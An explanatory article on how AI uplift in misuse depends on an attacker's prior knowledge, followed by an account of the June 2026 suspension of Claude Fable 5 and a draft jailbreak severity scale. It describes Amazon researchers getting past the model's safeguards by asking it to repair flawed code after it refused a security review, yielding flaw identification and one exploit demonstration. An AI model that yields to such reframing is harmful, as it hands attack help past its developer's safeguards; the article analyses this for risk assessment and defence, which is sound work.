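# How AI uplift in misuse depends on what the attacker already knows

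## What uplift is and why prior knowledge changes it

In AI safety, uplift is the extra ability that an AI model gives to someone who wants to do harm, compared with what that person could do without it. The term is used mostly in debates about cyberattacks and about biological and chemical weapons, where developers and governments must decide how tightly to guard a model. The amount of dangerous information in a model is a poor guide to its uplift. A model adds little if the people who would misuse it already know the material or can find it with a search engine, but it adds a great deal if it answers the one narrow question that separates a capable person from a working attack. Such questions became urgent in 2026, when a model was suspended over code with known flaws.

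### The comparison behind the word

Uplift is the difference between how well a certain kind of person does with the model and how well the same kind of person does without it. Statisticians call this difference a treatment effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of recommendations for running such trials, points out that nobody can observe one person with and without the model at the same time. Researchers therefore have to estimate one of the two results from other people, or from the same person at another time.

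The baseline is the result a person would get without the model but with their other tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, count only the gain beyond what conventional tools already allow, so the person in their baseline still has web search, documentation and ordinary software. A realistic baseline today also includes the other AI models that the person could use. A new model adds little if it only matches one that anyone can download, however capable it is.

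The right baseline depends on the decision. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, assume a world in which attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to matter. That baseline suits a defender who wants to know how AI as a whole has changed the threat. A developer deciding whether to release one more model needs a baseline that includes its rivals' models, and will usually find less uplift. Baselines also change over time. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies, and one described a "boiling frog" problem in which each new model looks like a small step from the last, while the total change since the beginning is large.

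The term "uplift" is slightly misleading, as Paskov and colleagues note, because some studies find no improvement. Uplift can be zero, or negative if a model wastes a person's time or misdirects them.

### Difference and ratio

A researcher can compare two success rates by subtracting one from the other or by dividing one by the other. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it, a difference of 40 percentage points and a ratio of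 3. These figures are unreliable because the groups were so small. If one more person in the internet-only group had succeeded, the difference would have been 20 points and the ratio 1.5.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units, so researchers can use it to compare tasks they score differently. It behaves oddly at both ends of the scale, though. When the unaided person has no chance of success, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that calls for the highest level of scrutiny, because the model has made an impossible task possible. But the ratio is infinite whether the person's chance rises from zero to one in two or to one in a million.

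A success rate cannot exceed 1, so a high baseline caps the ratio of aided to unaided success. Someone who succeeds 30% of the time unaided cannot have a ratio above about 3.3, even if the model makes success certain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. Applied to success rates, a cut-off of 5 would miss everyone whose baseline is above 20%, however much the model helped them. The ratio is therefore most sensitive to people whose baseline is close to zero.

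### What an attacker may already know

Prior knowledge covers the facts, skills and judgement that a person holds before opening the model. Three parts of it matter for misuse.

An attacker may know what to look for, such as which question to ask or which part of a system deserves attention. An attacker may also know how to judge an answer and reject a wrong one. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and audio often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Anyone can catch that mistake, but a beginner may lose days to a plausible error in a quantity or a line of code.

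Lastly, an attacker may know how to carry out the attack. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people gain it through practice and find it hard to put into words. Romero-Severson and colleagues regard lack of skill, more than lack of information, as the usual barrier for untrained people in biology.

Attackers differ in how much they know and what kind of knowledge they have. A novice has little or no training in the field, and an expert has training at a professional or doctoral level. A partly informed attacker falls between them and can do most of what an attack requires, but gets stuck at one or a few points. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the replies. Experts from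 a neighbouring field may use a model to work in an unfamiliar one. Specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. These differences are a reasonable expectation more than a measured result, and Chan and colleagues want future studies to report uplift separately for each level of expertise.

Skill with AI tools is another kind of prior knowledge, and gaining it can increase uplift even if the model stays the same. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning the tools.

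A bottleneck is the point where an attacker gets stuck. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), uses the word for any stage of an attack that presents significant hurdles, and concentrates its tests on those stages because help elsewhere changes little. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study by Aguirre, van Soest and Sperisen from the research institute RAND, also recommends measuring bottleneck tasks first. Where the bottleneck lies depends on the attacker as well as the attack, since a step that stops a novice may be routine for an expert.

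The Los Alamos pilot shows one. Nearly everyone in both groups succeeded on the first day, and everyone who reached the third day passed it. The second day decided the outcome, when three of five people with the model passed, compared with one of the four still participating without it.

### A worked example

Suppose an attack has three independent steps and fails unless all three succeed. Its chance of success is then the product of the chances at each step. A novice has a 0.1 chance at each step, and an expert has 0.9. A partly informed attacker has 0.9 at the first and third steps but only 0.1 at the second. An AI model then raises anyone's chance at the second step to 0.9 and changes nothing else.

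| Attacker | Chances at the three steps, unaided | Overall, unaided | Overall, with model | Ratio | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 9 | 0.008 |
| Partly informed attacker | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.729 | 9 | 0.648 |
| Expert | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 1 | 0 |

AI multiplies the chance of success by 9 for both the novice and the partly informed attacker, but the partly informed attacker's absolute gain is 81 times as large. The novice still fails more than 99 times in 100. The partly informed attacker goes from failing nearly every time to succeeding nearly three times in four, as often as the expert.

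If the chances of success at the three steps are a, b and c, and the model raises b to B, the ratio of the overall chances with and without the model is aBc/abc = B/b, because the other two steps cancel out. The difference is ac(B − b), which still depends on those two steps. In this example, what the attacker already knows about the steps the model doesn't help with has no effect on the ratio but a very large effect on the difference.

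If a novice's gaps close one at a time in the same example, the overall chance of success rises from 0.001 to 0.009, then to 0.081, then to 0.729. Each closed gap multiplies the chance by 9, but the last accounts for about 89% of the total gain, whether a model, a textbook or a university course closed the earlier ones. A model that raised all three steps to 0.9 would take the novice from 0.001 to 0.729, a larger gain than the partly informed attacker's by either measure, so the example doesn't show that novices matter less in general. The result depends more on what the person already knows when the help is narrower.

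Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets people do things they could not do before, from throughput uplift, which lets them do more and do it faster. An expert whose chance of success does not improve with AI may still gain a good deal of throughput uplift.

### What the independence assumption leaves out

Steps are independent if passing one does not change a person's odds of passing the next. In practice, people who can do one step tend to be able to do others. Suppose a task has three steps, and of a hundred beginners, ten can do every step and ninety can do none. The pass rate at each step is 0.1, but ten people in a hundred succeed overall, instead of the one in a thousand expected if the steps were independent. If a model raises the pass rate at the second step to 0.9, overall success does not change, because the eighty people it helped still fail the first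 and third steps. To predict uplift, researchers therefore need to know whether the same people pass each step, as well as the average pass rates.

Murray and colleagues, who model nine kinds of cyberattack, account for part of the dependence between steps by asking for the probability of each step given that the attacker has passed the one before, then multiplying these probabilities. They acknowledge that this method doesn't capture partly successful steps, good early work that makes later steps easier, or alternative paths to the same end. Their estimates show no strong link between an attacker's skill and the gain in the chance of success. This is weak evidence either way, because human experts supplied the estimates for only one of the nine attacks, and language models simulating experts supplied the rest.

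Retries can change the comparison even more. If each attempt takes little time or money and is independent of the last, a novice who makes a hundred attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success without the model and about 60% with it. The partly informed attacker was already almost certain to succeed at least once, so the model hardly changes the outcome. The large advantage in the table therefore applies only to attacks that take a lot of time or money to repeat, or that alert the defender when they fail. The ranking can change again when each group's gain is multiplied by the number of attackers in it.

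### Three ways to measure it

The most common design randomly assigns people to a group with the model or a group without it. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 were randomised trials with at least these two groups. With enough people, randomisation evens out prior knowledge between the groups, and the remaining difference in their results estimates the average effect for the kind of people recruited. A trial of novices therefore measures only how much novices gain. To compare novices with experts, researchers have to recruit both, measure their skill beforehand and randomise within each level. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing for the effect itself, and the median study in the interviews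 had only 110 participants. If experts nearly always succeed unaided, the trial also can't show much gain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that people in the control group may use AI too, because search engines now have it built in and participants may consult a chatbot after hours. If the AI helps them, the measured uplift shrinks.

In a crossover, each person works both with and without the model and so serves as their own control. Vaccaro and colleagues list one test of this kind, a cybersecurity test by Meta with 62 volunteers. Because a crossover removes differences in talent and training between people from the comparison, it is well suited to testing whether a person's gain depends on what they could do alone. Its weakness is that people learn from the first round. Those who use the model first may carry its explanations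 into the unaided round, and those who use it second have had practice. Researchers can let half the participants start in each condition and give everyone fresh tasks of similar difficulty, but participants will still remember what they learned. A subtler problem is that someone who scores badly unaided through bad luck will tend to score better in the other round anyway, so the weakest participants can seem to gain most from the model even when they do not.

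Some tests evaluate a model without a human user. Rodriguez and colleagues gave 50 hacking challenges to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, and it solved 11, including four of the eight easy ones and one of the twelve hard ones. Such tests are easy to repeat on every new model. They can show which steps a model is able to supply, and so which gaps in someone's knowledge it might fill. Researchers can also vary how much they tell the model at the start, as a stand-in for what an attacker would know. But these tests cannot show whether a person would ask for the right thing, notice a mistake or manage the practical work. Chan and colleagues cite a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology on which the leading model scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialities, and they caution that such a score does not establish an ability to carry out a whole experiment.

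The person contributes less when the AI system is an agent, which uses tools to carry out the task itself instead of only giving advice. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the person alone, the model alone and the two together. If a novice with the model does exactly as well as the model alone, the novice is probably just passing on its output, and prior knowledge no longer matters for that task. If an expert with the model does better than either one alone, the expertise still matters.

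## The Claude Fable 5 suspension over code with known flaws

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company switched both off for everyone. The controls were prompted by a report in which Amazon researchers got one of the models, Claude Fable 5, to work on software with known flaws. Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models gave the same help, so the report showed no uplift. Officials were more concerned with what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

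### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and only a small number of trusted organisations in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing could use it. Fable 5 was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. These classifiers were important because Anthropic rates the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

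Within days Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but agreed to repair it. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then brought up the finding on 11 June, during a White House call about something else. Officials referred him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also stressed a wider worry about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

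On Friday 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. US rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm and had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 pm it had suspended both models for all users. Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

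Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, return first for a list of government-approved organisations, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) calls the arrangement a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

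### What the government had to go on

Amazon was a credible source because it stood to lose from any damage to Anthropic. It offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service and had invested at least $13 billion in the company. Anthropic had said repeatedly that models of this class were too dangerous to give the public without strong safeguards, and an outside team had bypassed some of those safeguards within days. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was hard to call anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

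Officials did not accept that a comparison with other models settled the matter. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. That judgement covers everything the model can do, including what its safeguards normally block. It has some logic, because even a bypass that releases nothing dangerous is worrying if it suggests that the safeguards are weaker than the developer believed, and on 12 June nobody had had time to check whether they were.

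The strength of this argument depends on how much a small breach reveals about the chance of a large one. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it believes that Amazon's technique got only into that margin. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, Anthropic added that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. If that is right, Amazon's finding was the kind of small failure that Anthropic had predicted at launch. But the company was also asking officials to trust its own description of where the safety margin ended and the dangerous requests began.

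Officials had other worries at the time. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a report by the news site Semafor that the White House suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. In Tom's Hardware's account of Semafor's reporting, the suspicion was instead that such a group had gained access to Mythos, which would be a bigger problem. Nobody has explained the evidence for the suspicion, and Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, also report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, amid a dispute over which foreign organisations could use Mythos. The Amazon report may therefore have prompted the order without being its only cause, which makes the order poor evidence of how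 much the government thought the jailbreak would help an attacker.

An unnamed senior White House official said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment website. If accurate, this would confirm that the bypass worked but would not show how much it helped anyone.

### The comparison with weaker models

On 12 June Anthropic wrote that it had seen the technique used to identify a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. On 30 June it added that many models less capable than Fable 5 could identify the same flaws, including GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried eight other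 models on that task, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

If these results hold, someone who already had one of those eight models would have gained little or nothing from what Fable 5 did in the report. Anthropic had a strong interest in this finding, because it had filed to list its shares, investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and the controls had taken its two newest products off the market. Its account also gives no success rates or numbers of attempts. A model "could" produce a demonstration whether it succeeds every time or once in twenty tries, but an attacker who switched from the less reliable model to the more reliable one would gain uplift.

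The choice of flaws also limits the comparison. Anthropic described them as relatively simple, and problems that every model solves cannot separate strong models from weak ones. The results support only the conclusion that Amazon's report did not demonstrate uplift over other available models. They do not measure how far the model behind Fable 5 exceeds its rivals on harder work, where Anthropic says it is ahead.

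The outside experts who read the report were not alarmed. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read a copy that Anthropic sent her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she calls the behaviour ordinary defensive work that software maintainers need from a model every day. Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that Fable 5 had found bugs in at least four programs but that the information was "still a long way from dangerous", according to GeekWire.

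Moussouris is a more independent source than Anthropic, but not a fully independent one. She serves on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, whose order she was criticising. However, Anthropic chose her to read the report. She had also already spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive security work from an international export-control agreement, so she would probably have been sceptical of the order whatever the report contained. Her description of the report is still the most detailed one in public.

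Many of her colleagues agreed with her conclusion. On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals had signed it by the next day. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good", and that they were already using other models for the same work. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* notes that one such product, OpenAI's Daybreak, offered similar help with finding and patching flaws, and that the order did not cover it.

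The signatories know from daily use what other models can do, so the letter is useful evidence about the baseline. It is not an independent check on Amazon's results, because Moussouris's colleagues, as she acknowledged, had not yet read the report.

### Where the accounts conflict

Sacks said that the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company denied this to Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's opening position was "this is not a real issue". Officials described hours of talks early on Friday, but an Anthropic source described a 1 pm call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. Amodei argued by phone that the bypass was narrow, and officials who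 thought the danger was serious could easily have heard that as a refusal.

Anthropic's account also changed. Its 12 June statement covered only the identification of known, minor flaws, and the company first mentioned the exploit demonstration in its 30 June post. It did not mention that some of the flaws were artificial. According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with CVEs (catalogue numbers for publicly reported flaws) and new code in which they had planted flaws. "Previously known" is an odd description of a planted flaw, since the tester knows about it but nobody else could look it up.

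Moussouris also described the output differently, as scripts for testing repairs. She may have meant the same code that Anthropic called an exploit demonstration, but that can't be confirmed without the report.

Accounts differ on whether the behaviour was a "bypass" of the model's safeguards. Moussouris wrote in her post that it was not. Yet she had told the Washington Examiner, for *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), that the researchers were trying to get past those safeguards, and Anthropic calls the technique a method of bypassing them. Much of this disagreement is about wording, since everyone agrees that the model gave help after first refusing. The substantive disagreement is about whether it should have refused in the first place.

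### Three questions the dispute ran together

Participants on both sides moved between three separate claims: that the flaws were already known, that the technique needs known flaws to work, and that other tools gave the same help. The public evidence varies a good deal from claim to claim.

The people running the test, at least, already knew about the flaws. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used only CVEs and deliberately flawed code, and that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic's account is consistent with hers but does not mention the deliberately flawed code.

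This fact alone does not show that the uplift was zero. Publishing a flaw does not repair every computer that has it, and many people who can read a public notice could not write an exploit, the code or procedure that uses the flaw. Such a person knows where the flaw is but may still be unable to complete every other step of an attack, like the partly informed attacker who can manage two of three. Researchers can measure how much disclosing a flaw changes an attacker's chance of success, but the Amazon report, as its readers describe it, was not designed to do so.

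The public record does not show whether the technique needs code with known flaws. The people who have described the report mention only tests on known and planted flaws, so there are no results on anything else to compare. The choice of material is weak evidence either way, because testers often use known flaws so that they can check the model's answers. Neither Amazon nor the government released the report during the dispute. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, said on 16 June that officials had given few specifics about what had alarmed them, in an interview with Sy and Hudgins, *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*.

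If a technique works only on code with a known flaw, it helps only people who already have such code, and a threat assessor can count only those people as potential attackers. The tests of Fable 5 used code of this kind, so it would be a mistake to assume either that the limit applies to Fable 5 or that it doesn't.

There is a good deal of evidence on whether other tools gave the same help, and nearly all of it suggests that they did. Anthropic named the models it tested, the signatories of the open letter reported similar abilities in several of them, and Jassy's warning to Bessent extended to models from other laboratories. But only Anthropic has published results on the flaws in the report. Amazon's researchers might be able to supply others, since Moussouris says they put their requests to Mythos and Opus as well as to Fable 5. The public accounts of the report do not include Opus's results.

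On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to one model, whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and what technical evaluations lay behind its decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that the controls rested on national security concerns and were a step towards objective standards for reviewing models (Swift, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, 2026). He also said that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). These answers address the grounds and procedure for the order, but not the comparison between models that the four members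 had asked about.

### The classifier fix and its cost

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information with too little detail to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

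Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more. That number could matter more than the 99% block rate, because harmless requests to repair code must vastly outnumber malicious ones. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that one coding request in 10,000 uses the technique and that the classifier wrongly flags an extra 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 attempts and interrupt about 10,000 legitimate requests. False alarms would still outnumber attempts even if the extra error rate were only 0.1%.

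Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been too pessimistic about blocking the technique but right about the effect on defenders.

The security benefit is less clear. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration. If those tests were sound, blocking Fable 5 takes little away from an attacker. If they were not, the classifier may help more than Anthropic's argument implies, but the government also had better grounds for concern than the company acknowledged.

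After the relaunch, Anthropic published a fuller list of what its classifiers should block, along with a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The list classes fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign use, which the classifiers are not meant to block. It classes exploit development as high-risk use, which Anthropic aims to block in Fable 5. By that standard, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was harmless. The hardest part of the report to dismiss is the single exploit demonstration, which Anthropic left out of its first statement.

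## A severity scale based on what attackers can already get

When Anthropic and the US government argued over Fable 5, they had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In the first days of July 2026, just after the model returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS). It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Like uplift, the scale doesn't count help that attackers can already get elsewhere.

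### Four scores and a sum

An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Existing tools give the same help | Output matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many |
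| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works almost at once and the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

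The assessor then adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Adding makes sense if each extra point multiplies a jailbreak's severity by the same factor k. Scores of g, b, e and d then give a severity proportional to k^g × k^b × k^e × k^d, which equals k^(g+b+e+d). This formula is an interpretation, but it fits Anthropic's description of the scale as "logarithmic in spirit".

The formula also shows why capability gain needs a special rule. A score of 0 contributes a factor of k^0, which is 1, so it leaves the product of the other factors unchanged. That is reasonable for breadth, because a jailbreak that works on one flaw can still do harm. But a jailbreak that gives nobody anything new adds no danger, however widely it spreads, so Anthropic's rule stops the scoring when capability gain is zero and rates the finding CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell,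 2026) describes examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. Help with SQL injection, a common attack on databases, rates CJS-0 if it only repeats what ordinary tutorials teach.

Under this rule, a slight capability gain can lead to a very different rating from no gain. In a simplified version of the scale where every axis runs from 0 to 4, a broad, easy, public jailbreak would score 12 on the other three axes. A capability gain of 1 would bring its total to 13 out of 16, but a gain of 0 would make it CJS-0. That one point could depend on how reliably a rival model does the same task, a figure Anthropic left out of its June comparison. When Anthropic outlined the four axes on 30 June, it said only that a jailbreak would score "low" if weaker models could match it. Under the July draft, a finding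 gets a score if its capability gain is low but not if it is zero.

An assessor can set the final level above the sum but never below it. Anthropic suggests raising the level when no fix is likely soon, when a jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with other open findings, or when one output is alarming by itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely deployed software. Without that last exception, adding the scores could understate the danger of such a flaw. In the simplified version, a secret and laborious technique that works on only one flaw would total 4 out of 16 even with the highest capability gain, although the flaw might be in software that millions of computers run.

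A rule that allows only upward adjustments stops a company from arguing a bad score down at the end, but not from making generous judgements earlier, when it decides what counts as an existing tool. If capability gain is zero, the scoring has already stopped, so on a literal reading the company has no score left to raise at its discretion.

### Skill at hacking and skill at prompting

The assessor rates capability gain by asking whether the output would speed up someone who already knows how to hack or would help only novices. Ease of weaponization depends on how good at prompting language models a person must be to make the jailbreak work.

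A jailbreak can score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization, or the reverse. For example, a technique that takes days of expert prompting might produce first-rate exploits, while a prompt that anyone can paste in might only get the model to explain beginners' material.

Keeping the two apart is useful because the skills can come from different people. Someone good at prompting can write a jailbreak and post it online, where a skilled hacker who knows little about language models can copy it. Anthropic scores ease of weaponization assuming the attacker already has the jailbreak, so posting it raises the discoverability score. The hacker needs almost no prompting skill if the jailbreak is a finished prompt, but may still get stuck if it is a general method that users must adapt to each task.

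Output scores lower on capability gain if only an expert could tell which parts are correct. For example, a jailbroken model might list fifty possible flaws, of which only three are real. Anthropic reasons that the attacker still has to supply the expert judgement that the output was supposed to replace. This reasoning is sound for novices, who may be unable to tell a real flaw from a plausible mistake.

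It is less convincing for experts. Suppose an expert needs an hour to check each of the fifty candidates. Finding the three real flaws then takes about 17 hours each, far less than if finding one unaided takes a month. The rule can therefore lower the score of a jailbreak that greatly speeds up experts, even though such speedups earn the highest score on the same axis. An assessor would have to compare the time the expert spends sorting candidates with the time they would otherwise have spent searching.

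### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell is a critical flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in many Java programs. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic gives three examples in which a jailbroken model finds the flaw, doing essentially the same thing each time. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find it then, so the jailbreak counts as more severe than in the third. The third is set in the present, when every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

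Capability gain is zero only when other tools already give the same help with the same step. The zero in these examples is easy to accept because they involve finding the flaw, which a scanner now does for almost anyone. Writing an exploit for a known flaw is a different step. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or from the patch that fixes the flaw, so it blocks the automatic generation of exploits.

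Anthropic could assume what tools existed in 2021, but an assessor with a new finding has to try other models and scanners. If they all fail, that may be because the assessor didn't use them well. The baseline is hardest to establish just after a flaw becomes public, when some attackers have a working tool and most do not. Any score needs a date, and a new check when the available tools change.

### Which requests Fable 5 should refuse

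Anthropic also compares Fable 5 with other tools when deciding what the model should refuse. It sorts cyber requests into four classes. In the table, "dual use" means the activity is useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Class | Examples | Intended response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, theft of data, attacks on the internet's backbone | Block all of it |
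| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

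Most prohibited activities are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. High-risk activities are everyday work for security professionals. Whether one is a legitimate test or a crime depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, which is rarely clear from the text of a request.

Finding flaws falls into one of two classes, depending on what attackers can already find without Fable 5. Blocking Fable 5 from finding a flaw that many models can find mainly hinders people who want to repair it. If no other model can find the flaw, a block still hinders defenders, but it also keeps the flaw from attackers who would have had no other way to find it. Anthropic also wants to block the discovery of very complex flaws that usually only top experts can find.

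Anthropic defends its permissive side by noting that security researchers and the US government have long favoured finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly. That argument is strongest when the finder tells the software's maintainers. Attackers keep the flaws they find secret, so the case for letting Fable 5 find common flaws depends more on other tools being available than on the benefits of disclosure.

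Repairing an identified flaw is safer because someone has already found it, and the model mainly contributes a fix. But if nobody has said where the flaws are, a request to repair code can also be a request to find them. Amazon's researchers got help in roughly this way after Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems. The benign class covers only simple or already identified flaws, but a classifier has to distinguish these from difficult unknown ones before anyone knows what the code contains. Even if it also checks the model's answer, it has to estimate whether another model would have found the same flaw.

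### The CNAS axes

A few days before Anthropic outlined its scale, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). The paper recommends that the government judge a jailbreak by its universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion.

CNAS's universality axis resembles Anthropic's breadth but also counts different fields. It runs from a jailbreak that works for one prompt, through one that works for many prompts in a single field, to one that works across several fields. A technique that unlocks help with both hacking and biological weapons would therefore score high on universality, while Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks.

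Depth, which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single exchange, those that last through a longer conversation, and those that hold while the model works as an agent on a long task. It affects how much the attacker needs to know, since an agent may do steps that the attacker could not. Anthropic's ease of weaponization captures some of this because the score rises when the model does more of the work, but it combines how long the jailbreak lasts with how much prompting skill it takes.

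Unlocks measures how dangerous the released content is, from minor or already available capabilities to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach. It is close to capability gain, but doesn't separately measure whether experts or only novices benefit. Diffusion measures how widely available the jailbreak is. At the low end only one highly skilled team can use it, in the middle less capable groups pass methods around, and at the high end anyone can look up a published technique or copy a ready-made prompt. Anthropic splits this into discoverability and ease of weaponization, which is more precise because a published technique that still takes great skill to use would score high on discoverability and low on ease.

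### When rival tools improve

Under a moving baseline, a jailbreak is rated less severe whenever someone else's tools improve, even if attackers as a whole become more dangerous. For example, if a rival company released a model that writes exploits for anyone who asks, a jailbreak that makes Fable 5 write the same exploits would drop to CJS-0 that day.

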